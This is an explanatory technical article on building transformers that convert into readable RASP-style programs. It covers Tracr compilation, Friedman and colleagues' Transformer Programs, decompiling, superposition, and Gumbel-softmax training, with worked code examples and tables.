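# Transformers that convert into readable programs: RASP-style constraints, their accuracy cost and the difficulty of training them

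## Transformers, the RASP language, and conversion in both directions

A transformer is a neural network that processes all the positions in a sequence, such as a sentence or a string of digits, in parallel. Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are stored in large tables with no visible steps, names or conditions. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the procedure behind these numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to turning a complicated binary file back into readable source code.

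A smaller line of research restricts a transformer before training so that every part corresponds to an instruction in a small programming language modelled on RASP. The restricted network is trained on data, and a converter then turns it into code that a person can read and run. The models so far are small. Most of the tasks are exercises such as sorting a list or checking brackets, and a few are small text benchmarks.

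### Inside a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and single letters or digits in most experiments in this field. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the standard design adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Every layer then reads from the vector at each position and adds its result to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues.

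Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that work independently, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of each position's query with every position's key. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head averages the values using those weights. In symbols, the result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and d is the length of a key. The head then applies a final projection to this result and adds it to the residual stream.

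Feed-forward layers alternate with the attention layers. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns each vector into a score for every output symbol, and the symbol with the highest score is the output.

A transformer can use a single attention head and a feed-forward layer to replace each letter of "draw" with the capital form of the letter before it. Counting positions from 0, the "a" at position 2 should become "R". The head's query at position 2 encodes the number 1, its key at each position encodes that position's number, and its value encodes the letter. If a match scores 10 and every mismatch scores 0, softmax gives position 1 a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3), about 99.99 per cent, so the head copies "r". The feed-forward layer then maps "r" to "R", and the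 classifier outputs it. Position 0 has no letter before it, but its attention weights must still sum to 1, so anyone who builds such a head by hand must handle this case.

### RASP and its three operations

Recurrent networks, an older architecture, process one token at a time, and researchers have long used finite automata as a simplified model of what they compute. Transformers had no such model until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed one in the form of a programming language, Restricted Access Sequence Processing (RASP).

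Every object in a RASP computation is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with one row and one column per position. The sequence `tokens` holds the input and `indices` holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The programmer builds the rest from three kinds of operation:

- An element-wise function computes a new value at each position from values already at that position, as in `indices + 1`. It corresponds to a feed-forward layer.
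- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, which is a rule that a key and a query either satisfy or fail. It returns a table in which row i, column j is true if key j and query i satisfy the rule. The table corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values, and for each row averages the values in the true columns. It corresponds to the averaging step of an attention head.

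With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the predicate "less than", the first row of the table selects one position, the second row two and the third row all three. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 over that table gives 10, 15, 20. Where a row selects a single position, `aggregate` returns that position's value unchanged, so a program can also move letters, which can't be averaged.

RASP excludes operations that a transformer cannot perform. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the two values being compared. Weiss and colleagues also warned against expecting to write a strong language model in RASP, since no one can write one as an explicit program in any language.

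Their program for reversing a string takes three lines, given here with slightly different names:

```
opposite = length - 1 - indices
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
output   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "draw", `length` is 4 at every position and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, so `opposite` is 3, 2, 1, 0. The second line compares each position's `opposite` value, the query, with every position number, the key. It produces this selection matrix (T for true, F for false), and the last column shows what the third line then copies:

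| Output position | Query | Key 0 ("d") | Key 1 ("r") | Key 2 ("a") | Key 3 ("w") | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | F | F | F | **T** | w |
| 1 | 2 | F | F | **T** | F | a |
| 2 | 1 | F | **T** | F | F | r |
| 3 | 0 | **T** | F | F | F | d |

The result is "ward". The program uses the input's length without showing how it is computed. No single position holds the length, so RASP computes it with attention. It takes a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere and averages it over all positions, which gives 1/4 for a four-letter input. An element-wise function then inverts 1/4 to 4. Reversal therefore needs two attention steps, first to find the length and then to move the letters, which corresponds to two transformer layers with one head each.

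Weiss and colleagues checked this prediction by training standard transformers on the task. Models of the predicted size averaged 99.9 per cent test accuracy. With only one layer, accuracy fell to 23.1 per cent, and giving that layer two heads and a wider embedding raised it only to 41.2 per cent. In a trained model, the second layer's attention pattern matched the `flip` table. The first layer's head favoured the last position, whereas the hand-written program averages evenly over all positions, so even on this simple task training found a different way to compute the length.

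### Tracr: from a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs but did not cover the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer without any training.

Tracr first traces the program into a graph of operations. It then lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite. Using a library of hand-made blocks, it converts each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention block and each element-wise function into a feed-forward block. It places the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks whose results it uses, then writes out the weight matrices.

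The layout of the residual stream keeps the finished model readable. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace throughout the network, orthogonal (at right angles) to the subspaces of all other variables, so a block can read one variable without picking up the others. A categorical variable, which has a fixed list of possible values, gets one dimension per value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot vector). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds its value.

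The main worked example in the paper computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input letters, their positions and some fixed markers. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 into the thirteenth wherever the letter is "x". An attention head then averages that dimension over the current and earlier positions and writes the result into the fourteenth. For the input "xacx", the fourteenth dimension holds 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 at the four positions.

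Some of Tracr's engineering also matters for the trainable models. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which leaves unselected positions with almost no weight. Softmax also can't produce a row in which no position is selected, so Tracr puts a special token at the start of every input, and a head that finds no match copies from there. That would also handle position 0 in the "draw" example. A head may carry categorical values only if it never selects more than one position at a time, because the average of the one-hot vectors for "a" and "c" is half of each and represents neither letter.

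Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools, which produce explanations of networks. Nobody has the true explanation of an ordinary trained network to compare these with, but for a compiled model the true explanation is the program it was compiled from. Researchers still use compiled models this way. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two RASP programs that detect the letter pair "ab" in different ways, confirms that they agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of one to four letters, and then tries out its measures of mechanism on the pair. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two ready-made collections, one of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

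Compiled models are easy test cases, though. They lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard transformers, and their variables align with the coordinate axes, so a weak tool may find them by luck. Lindner and colleagues themselves regard success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement.

### Why the way back is hard

Nothing in training favors such a tidy layout. In a standard transformer, many components share the residual stream's limited space. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues noted, and a model may have dozens of layers. A network can represent more features (properties of the input that it keeps track of) than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

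Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of each neighbour's value. This interference does little harm as long as two features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out. The number of almost-orthogonal directions can grow exponentially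 with the number of dimensions.

With superposition, someone converting a network into a program can't start from a list of its variables and where each one is stored. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trained network's features are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. These estimates are hard to check. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool for estimating features, can score nearly as well on several standard evaluations when its directions have barely moved from their random starting points.

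A transformer can be hard to interpret even without superposition. Its variables need not line up with the axes, because rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Different heads may also write into the same subspace, which makes it hard to tell which head supplied what a later layer reads. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, cited this shared space as a difficulty for interpretability and saw no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program.

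An experiment with Tracr shows that a compiled model's labels can become inaccurate when the model is compressed. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights of compiled models and trained only a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting model went from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. In an 8-dimensional version, the variables needed for the task mostly kept separate dimensions, the useless ones disappeared and some others overlapped. A compressed sorting model gave almost perfect answers, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original (the average cosine similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The original stored each number's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to have used a single number. The source program was therefore no longer an exact description of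 the model, even though training explicitly rewarded matching the original layer by layer.

### Three different conversions

Work that links transformers and programs falls into three groups, and their results do not carry over from one to another.

Compiling a program into weights is the best understood direction. A person writes the algorithm and the compiler reproduces it in the weights, so the model's mechanism is known in advance, but the model has learned nothing from data. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) names two languages later than Tracr that have their own compilers, ALTA and PSL, and trains an existing language model to take on the internal representations of a Tracr-compiled algorithm. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) introduced PSL in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* and used it to build transformers that fill in symbolic templates.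 Most recently, Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled exact arithmetic directly into existing language models of three and four billion parameters.

Friedman and colleagues train a restricted transformer and then convert it into a program. They call the resulting models Transformer Programs. The network learns its algorithm from data but may take only forms that correspond to RASP-like instructions, with separate named variables in the residual stream, much as in Tracr. These restrictions make the conversion mechanical and exact. The difficult step is instead training, which must find a good program among those the restrictions allow.

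Extraction starts from a standard transformer trained without such limits. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) described this inverse of Tracr as an open problem and offered a method for small GPT-2-style models. They proved that such a model can be translated exactly into their dialect of RASP, provided its layer normalisation acts as a linear operation. However, the direct translation grows exponentially with model size, so it yields a readable program only if most of it is unnecessary.

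In software, a compiler turns readable source into machine code, and the reverse is usually called decompiling. Converting a transformer into a program is closer to decompiling, though people sometimes call it "compiling". Friedman and colleagues use "decompiling" for printing a restricted model as Python, where the code matches the network by construction. Huang and colleagues use it for extracting programs from ordinary models, where they simplify the program and have to measure how often it still gives the network's answer. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, use it for training a second network to recover RASP code from the transformer weights that Tracr produces. That network reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it wrote were functionally equivalent to the originals. Because Tracr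 lays out its weights in an orderly way, the result is weak evidence about networks that learned their weights from data.

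## How a Transformer Program is built and converted into code

Friedman and colleagues kept the layers of a standard transformer but restricted each attention head and feed-forward layer to reading a few named variables from the residual stream and applying a rule that a person could write out in full. Training determines which variables each one reads and which rule it applies.

### A residual stream of named variables

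In the simplest model, each position starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Each has cardinality k and is stored as a one-hot vector in k columns of the residual stream. The smallest example that Friedman and colleagues trained uses k = 10, enough for its ten vocabulary items and ten positions. Its stream therefore starts with 20 columns, exactly two of which contain a 1 at any position.

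A standard attention head gets its query by multiplying the whole vector by a learned matrix. With 20 columns in and 10 out, that matrix would have 200 free numbers, and the query could be a blend of everything in the stream. In a Transformer Program the only thing left to learn about this step is which variable the head uses. A one-hot vector called a gate, written π, records the choice and determines the whole matrix:

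W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; πₘI]

Here m is the number of variables in the stream, I is the k × k identity matrix, and the semicolons separate vertically stacked blocks. If π = (0, 1), the first block is all zeros and the second is the identity, so the multiplication returns `positions` unchanged. Each head has three gates, which select its query, key and value variables. In the finished code, each gate becomes a variable name in a function call.

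The rule for writing is just as strict. A standard head adds its output to columns that other heads also use. In a Transformer Program the output forms a new variable, which goes into k new columns at the end of the stream:

xᵢ = [xᵢ₋₁; h(xᵢ₋₁)]

This is equivalent to ordinary addition in a stream that has its full width from the start, with zeros in the columns not yet in use. Friedman and colleagues took the idea of dedicated subspaces from Tracr. With this layout, the address of a variable shows which head produced it.

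The drawback is that each head widens the stream by k columns. An attention-only model with L layers and H heads per layer ends with (2 + L × H) × k columns, which hold two input variables and one variable for each head. Two layers of one head each with k = 10 give 40 columns, while three layers of eight heads with k = 16 give 416. The gates also get harder to set, because in the larger model they select from 2 variables in the first layer and 18 in the third.

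### Categorical attention

Once the gates have fixed the query and key variables, a predicate determines which key values match each query value. The programmer writes this predicate in RASP, but in a Transformer Program training has to find it, as a k × k matrix of 0s and 1s with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Every row contains exactly one 1, so each query value matches exactly one key value, though several query values may match the same one. Friedman and colleagues chose this form because it keeps the rules short, but a single head therefore cannot express "less than", where one query value has to match many key values.

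A single predicate can be enough to solve a very simple task. In *Reproduction Blog*, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues trained a one-layer program to shift letters one place to the left, moving the first to the end, so that "abcd" becomes "bcda". On eight-token inputs, one head learned to match each of positions 1 to 6 with the next position, position 7 with position 1, and position 0, which holds a start marker, with itself. Copying the tokens from those positions gives the answer, and the program was right every time.

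The head computes its scores for all pairs of positions with one formula:

S = (xW_Q) W_predicate (xW_K)ᵀ

The first factor has one row per position, containing the one-hot query value. Multiplying it by the predicate matrix replaces each query value with the key value it should match. The last factor holds the actual key values, and multiplying by it compares this expected value with the value at every position, giving 1 where they match and 0 elsewhere. Since every matrix contains only 0s and 1s, S is the same true-or-false table that `select` produces in RASP.

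As in Tracr, a head that carries categorical values may select only one position for each query. Friedman and colleagues enforce this with hard attention, where the head copies the value from the position with the highest score. This rule does not determine which position to copy from when a row of S contains no 1s or more than one.

The model adds 1 − maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ to the score of the first position in each row. This is 1 if the row has no match and 0 otherwise, so a query without a match copies from the start of the sequence, where the data contain a start marker. To choose between several matches, the model multiplies each score by a factor that depends on distance from the query. In most of the experiments, the factor falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N at a distance of N, the length of the sequence. The query's own position also gets 1/N, which is lower than the factor for any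 other position. The head therefore attends to the nearest other match, and to its own position only if nothing else matches.

### The in-context learning example

Friedman and colleagues introduce the design with a small task that needs only categorical attention. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter. If that letter has appeared before, the model should output the digit that followed it, and otherwise "unknown". For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. Each training sequence randomly assigns digits to letters, so the model has to take the pairings from the input instead of memorising them. This makes the task a simple form of in-context learning.

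One head is not enough, because a head that matched the final "a" with the earlier "a" could copy only what is stored at that position, and the digit is at the next one. The trained model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. A mask prevents each position from attending to itself or to later positions.

The converter produced a Python program from it. The version below follows Friedman and colleagues but has shorter names and omits some branches:

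```
def rule_1(q_pos, k_pos):
    if q_pos in {1, 9}: return k_pos == 0
    if q_pos in {2}:    return k_pos == 1
    if q_pos in {3}:    return k_pos == 2
    # ... and so on up to position 8

pattern_1 = select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1)
previous  = aggregate(pattern_1, tokens)

def rule_2(q_token, k_previous):
    if q_token in {"a"}: return k_previous == "a"
    if q_token in {"b"}: return k_previous == "b"
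    # ... likewise for "c" and "d"

pattern_2 = select_closest(previous, tokens, rule_2)
found     = aggregate(pattern_2, tokens)
```

The function `select_closest` takes the keys, the queries and the rule, in that order. It applies the two conventions from above, defaulting to the first token and preferring the nearest match. The first head uses `positions` as both query and key, and `tokens` as its value. Its rule matches almost every position with the one before it, so at those positions `previous` holds the token one place to the left.

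The second head uses `tokens` as the query and `previous` as the key. A query of "a" matches a position where `previous` is "a", in other words a position that comes directly after an "a". The head then copies the token at that position, which is the digit. For "a1b2b2a", with the start marker at position 0, the variables come out as follows:

| Position | Token | `previous` | Second head copies from | `found` | Correct answer |
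|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 (no match) | start | none needed |
| 1 | a | start | 0 (no match) | start | unknown |
| 2 | 1 | a | 0 (no match) | start | none needed |
| 3 | b | 1 | 0 (no match) | start | unknown |
| 4 | 2 | b | 0 (no match) | start | none needed |
| 5 | b | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | 0 (no match) | start | none needed |
| 7 | a | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1** |

At position 7 the query is "a". The only position with "a" in `previous` is position 2, and the token there is 1. The "b" at position 3 would match positions 4 and 6, but the mask excludes later positions, so the query falls back on the start marker. This is useful because the classifier can treat "start" in `found` as the sign of a new letter and answer "unknown". The second rule has a separate branch for digits, which matches them with a padding marker that never occurs in `previous`, so they also fall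 back on the start marker.

At the end, four of the 40 columns in the stream at position 7 contain a 1, representing the token "a", position 7, the previous token 2 and the found digit 1. Elhage and colleagues had earlier described the same two-step pattern in ordinary attention-only transformers and called it an "induction head".

The first rule also wrongly matches position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm because the ten-token sequences end at position 9, so no later query uses what the first head writes there. Nothing in the data pushed that row of the matrix towards position 8. The code therefore differs slightly from the summary "copies the previous token", though that summary correctly describes how the head is used.

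The program gave the correct answer on every held-out test sequence. It came from the model with the lowest test loss among five that Friedman and colleagues trained from different random starts. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) reran the original method on the task before testing their own changes to it. They also got 100 per cent, with a program of 107 lines.

Even a model this small has about 2 × 10²² possible programs. The first head has two options for each of its three gates and the second has three, which gives 8 × 27 combinations, and each head's predicate matrix has 10 options for each of its 10 rows. That is too many programs to try one by one, so training replaces each choice with a weighted mixture of the options and gradually shifts the weight onto one option.

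### Counting with numerical attention

A categorical head copies from only one position, so its output doesn't show how many positions matched. Several of the standard test tasks depend on counting. In the histogram task, for example, the model must output at each position how often that position's token occurs in the input.

For this purpose Friedman and colleagues added a numerical variable called `ones`, which is 1 at every position, and a second kind of head. A numerical head has a categorical query, a categorical key and a predicate matrix, as before, but its value variable is numerical and it adds up the values at all matching positions:

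outputᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ · value[j]

The values at all matching positions are summed, without hard attention or a fallback, so the sum is 0 if nothing matches. If the predicate matches each digit with itself and the value is `ones`, the input 1, 5, 1, 2 gives the histogram 2, 1, 2, 1.

This operation computes a sum rather than the weighted average of a standard attention head, so it isn't strictly attention. A standard transformer can do the same job with an attention head followed by a feed-forward layer, which is how Tracr compiles RASP's counting operation. Friedman and colleagues built the combination in as a single part, so a Transformer Program does not have to learn it.

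Numerical heads in later layers can add up the counts from earlier ones. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, traced a histogram program on an input of seven 4s. One head counts 7 at each of these positions, and a second head adds the seven counts to get 49. The values are always whole numbers, and they can be no larger than the maximum input length for a first-layer head, or the square of that length for a head that sums first-layer counts. This limit matters for the conversion because a later part that reads such a variable then has only a finite list of possible inputs.

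To see how much these heads contribute, Friedman and colleagues also trained models with only categorical variables. The best model's per-symbol accuracy fell from 100 to 83.2 per cent on the histogram task, from 98.4 to 55.9 per cent on double histogram, which asks how many different tokens share the current token's count, and from 75.7 to 64.1 per cent on ranking tokens by frequency. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent on reversal, sorting and the two bracket tasks, even though counting unmatched brackets is the obvious way to solve the bracket tasks.

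### Feed-forward layers as lookup tables

A feed-forward layer in a Transformer Program reads two variables, which its gates select, and writes one new categorical variable, whereas a standard feed-forward layer can read every column of the stream. The designer decides in advance whether the two inputs are categorical or numerical. Within a layer, the attention heads run first, so a feed-forward layer can use what they have written.

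Between its inputs and its output the layer is an ordinary small network, with one hidden layer and real-valued weights:

z = one-hot(argmax f(xW_in))

The function f is as opaque as any other network, but nobody has to interpret it because a table can describe the layer completely. The table is made by running f once on each combination of its two categorical inputs. If each input has k possible values, there are k² combinations, which is 64 for k = 8 and 256 for k = 16. The layer is limited to two inputs to keep this table small, since three inputs with k = 16 would need 4,096 entries.

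Numerical inputs work the same way, though the tables can be larger. If inputs have at most eight tokens, two first-layer counts, each between 0 and 8, have 81 possible pairs of values. Two sums of counts, each between 0 and 64, have 4,225.

Part of a double histogram program shows a numerical head and a table working together, again with shortened names:

```
pattern = select(tokens, tokens, same_digit)
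count   = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)

def table(count):
    if count in {0, 1}: return 4
    return 0
```

On the input 1, 5, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 1, 2, 1, and the table turns them into 0, 4, 0, 4. The correct answers are 1, 2, 1, 2, because only the digit 1 occurs twice, while 5 and 2 both occur once. The 0 and 4 in the code are category labels rather than quantities: 4 means "this digit occurs once" and 0 means "more than once". In the classifier weights, 0 favours the answers 1 and 2 and counts against larger ones, while 4 favours answers above 1. Friedman and colleagues point out that in inputs this short, a digit that occurs many times is unlikely to share its count with another digit. The table provides only a useful clue to the answer, and the finished program combines many such clues.

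A table with two different inputs can detect combinations. In a program that checks whether brackets match, one feed-forward layer reads the previous token and the current one and returns category 13 if they are "(}" or "{)", either of which makes the whole string invalid.

### Word embeddings made of categories

For vocabularies of fewer than 100 items, the token variable is a fixed one-hot vector. For English text, Friedman and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common words. A single variable with 10,000 values would need a predicate matrix with 100 million entries, so they instead describe each word by several smaller categorical variables, whose values are learned in training. Their model for finding names in news text uses four variables with 32 values each, which takes 128 columns and allows about a million different codes for the 10,000 words.

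The variables have no meaning in advance, so a reader has to infer what each value means by listing the words that share it. In the news model, the value that covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England" is easy to recognise, but the one that covers "during", "leader", "quoted" and "manager" is not. Words can also end up with identical codes. In the part of the embedding table that Friedman and colleagues printed for a question classifier, "when" and "date" have the same value in all four listed variables, so the program can't use those variables to tell the two words apart.

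### From trained network to Python

During training, every gate and every row of every predicate matrix is a probability distribution over options, and the network, called the soft model at this stage, computes with blends of those options. To extract a program, the converter takes the most probable option for each choice and replaces the blended attention with hard attention. This produces the hard model, in which every choice before the classifier is definite. The converter then prints the hard model as Python.

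The second step preserves the model's behaviour by design, but the first can change it if the soft model relies on a blend of two variables, because that step removes one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy of the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately.

The converter turns each gate into a variable name in a function call. Each predicate matrix becomes a function with one `if` branch per query value, and each feed-forward layer becomes a function that lists the outputs for all possible inputs. A small library supplies the fixed operations, such as `select_closest` and `aggregate_sum`. Names follow the position in the network, so `attn_0_3_outputs` is the variable written by head 3 of layer 0.

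Printed this way, the code is correct but long, and Friedman and colleagues shorten it with a few simple steps:

- Query values that match the same key value share a branch. One head in the bracket program matches 15 of the 16 positions with the same category, so its rule needs two branches instead of sixteen.
- In a lookup table, the most common output becomes the default at the end of the function, and only the exceptions need a condition.
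- If a feed-forward layer has selected the same variable for both of its inputs, the converter prints a function of one variable. The double histogram table above is a case of this.
- Branches that no input can reach disappear.

None of these steps changes the program's output, and together they cut one program for reversing a string from 1,893 lines to 713. The converter also replaces internal numbers with readable symbols where it can, by tracing each variable back to its source. For instance, if a head copies values from `tokens`, its output must also consist of tokens, so the code can print "a" instead of 3. The outputs of feed-forward layers have no such source and keep their arbitrary numbers, which is why labels like 13 and 4 appear in the examples above.

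Friedman and colleagues chose to print the model as code that works with a standard Python debugger, so a person can stop the program halfway through an input and inspect any variable. The same model could have been printed in many other forms.

### What the readable rules leave out

The final classifier is an ordinary linear layer with real-valued weights. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues divide the model into a "discrete feature extractor" and a "continuous feature classifier". All the rules and tables described so far belong to the extractor. The classifier's weights are stored in a separate file, which the Python program loads when it runs.

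The file is a table with a column for each possible answer, a row for each value of each categorical variable, and one row for each numerical variable. To choose an answer at some position, the program takes the row for each categorical variable's current value and multiplies each numerical variable's row by that variable's current count. It adds these rows together and picks the answer with the highest total, so it can never produce a label that has no column.

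Lee and colleagues did this addition by hand for a histogram program on an input of seven 4s, where the correct answer is 7. The table gives the scores at the first of the seven positions for the two leading answers:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of the counts (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

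The program counts the 4s correctly, but this count pushes the score towards 6, though someone reading the code would probably assume that it produces the answer 7. The program correctly answers 7 because of the second head's value of 49, which has a weight of about 3.93 for answer 7 and 2.10 for answer 6. The Python code shows exactly how the program obtains 7 and 49, but it doesn't include the weights that determine the answer from them.

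The text classification models must produce one answer for a whole sentence, so they average the final vectors over all positions and apply the classifier to the average.

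## Training discrete choices with the Gumbel-softmax

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and its gradient gives how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The method depends on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the loss, which discrete choices don't guarantee.

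A gate that selects `tokens` can't move slightly towards `positions`. Each option could instead have a real-valued score, or logit, with the head using the highest-scoring option. But if the logits are 1.0 for `tokens` and 0.5 for `positions`, raising the second to 0.6 doesn't change which option the head uses. As Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution*, the derivative of the argmax, the operation that picks the highest-scoring option, is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined. The gradient therefore doesn't show whether another option would have been better.

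Trying every combination is also impractical, even for a single head. Using the same count as for the in-context learning model, a categorical head that can read m variables has m³ × kᵏ settings. In most of the algorithmic tasks, a first-layer head has m = 2 and k = 8, which gives 2³ × 8⁸ = 134,217,728 settings. Raising k to 16 gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰, and the total for several heads is the product of their counts. Each setting would also need its own classifier weights.

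### From argmax to a noisy softmax

Friedman and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax, a method that two groups developed independently in 2016. Most researchers now use the name from Jang, Gu and Poole's *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), while Maddison and colleagues called it the Concrete distribution. The method treats each choice as a random draw, and training adjusts the probabilities.

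The Gumbel-softmax builds on an older result, the Gumbel-max trick. For each option i with logit aᵢ, the trick draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), which has a Gumbel distribution. It then selects the option with the largest aᵢ + gᵢ. It selects option i with probability proportional to exp(aᵢ), so the result is an exact sample from the softmax of the logits.

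This holds because −log uᵢ is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. Dividing that time by exp(aᵢ) gives the waiting time for an event with rate exp(aᵢ). Since aᵢ + gᵢ equals −log(−log uᵢ / exp(aᵢ)), the largest sum belongs to the event that comes first, and each event's probability of coming first is proportional to its rate.

All the randomness now comes from noise that doesn't depend on the logits, but the argmax is still there. The second step replaces it with a softmax at temperature τ:

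yᵢ = exp((aᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σₗ exp((aₗ + gₗ)/τ)

As τ approaches 0, y approaches a one-hot vector. As τ grows, the options approach equal weights. At any temperature above 0 the function is smooth, so it has a usable derivative. Taking logarithms gives log yᵢ = (aᵢ + gᵢ)/τ − log Σₗ exp((aₗ + gₗ)/τ), and the derivative of this with respect to aⱼ is (δᵢⱼ − yⱼ)/τ, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by yᵢ gives the derivative of yᵢ itself:

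∂yᵢ/∂aⱼ = yᵢ(δᵢⱼ − yⱼ)/τ

The second head in the in-context learning example has three variables to choose from. Suppose that one of its gates has the logits 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0, and that the noise in one draw is 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3:

| Variable | Logit | Noise | Sum | Weight at τ = 3 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.374 | 0.409 | 0.000000002 |
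| `positions` | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.999999998 |
| `previous` | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.227 | 0.091 | about 10⁻⁷⁴ |

The noise gives `positions` the highest score in this draw, although over many draws `tokens` would score highest about 51 per cent of the time and `positions` 31 per cent. At τ = 3 the head reads a blend of all three variables, while at τ = 0.01 it reads almost only `positions`.

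### Blurred choices and sharp choices

In this draw, the derivative of the weight of `positions` with respect to its own logit is 0.080 at τ = 3 and 0.250 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.01 it is 0.0000002, so gradient descent again learns almost nothing. But if the noise for `tokens` had been 0.4 instead of 0.2, the two leading options would have tied, and the derivative at τ = 0.01 would have been 25. At low temperatures the gradient is close to zero in most draws and very large in a few, so its variance is high. At τ = 3, by contrast, this derivative cannot exceed 0.083.

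The steadier gradients at high temperatures are biased. They are computed for a network that uses blends, and a change that improves the blend may make the final program worse. In a simulation reported in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), single estimates of the gradient at τ = 1 lay close together, but their average drifted further from the true value as the simulation ran on. At a low temperature, the single estimates varied widely.

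Jang and colleagues anneal the temperature, starting high and lowering it during training. They tested the method on predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using two layers of 20 variables with ten options each. The test loss, measured after making the choices discrete, was 59.0, against 73.1 for an unbiased alternative that samples discrete choices and makes the successful ones more likely. But they didn't need annealing for this task, and Maddison and colleagues also kept their temperatures fixed. Neither group was training a network that had to become a readable program.

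A variant, the straight-through estimator, uses the discrete choice when the network computes its answer and the soft choice only when it computes the gradient. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) writes it as

y = y_soft + stopgrad(y_hard − y_soft)

where `stopgrad` marks a term that the gradient computation treats as constant. The two soft terms cancel in the value of y, so the network already runs as a discrete network during training, and making the choices discrete at the end changes nothing. The gradient is still wrong, because it belongs to a computation that the network didn't perform. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They noted that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer, but that this is no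 longer guaranteed through several. In the digit experiment, the straight-through version of the Gumbel-softmax did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with a loss of 59.7.

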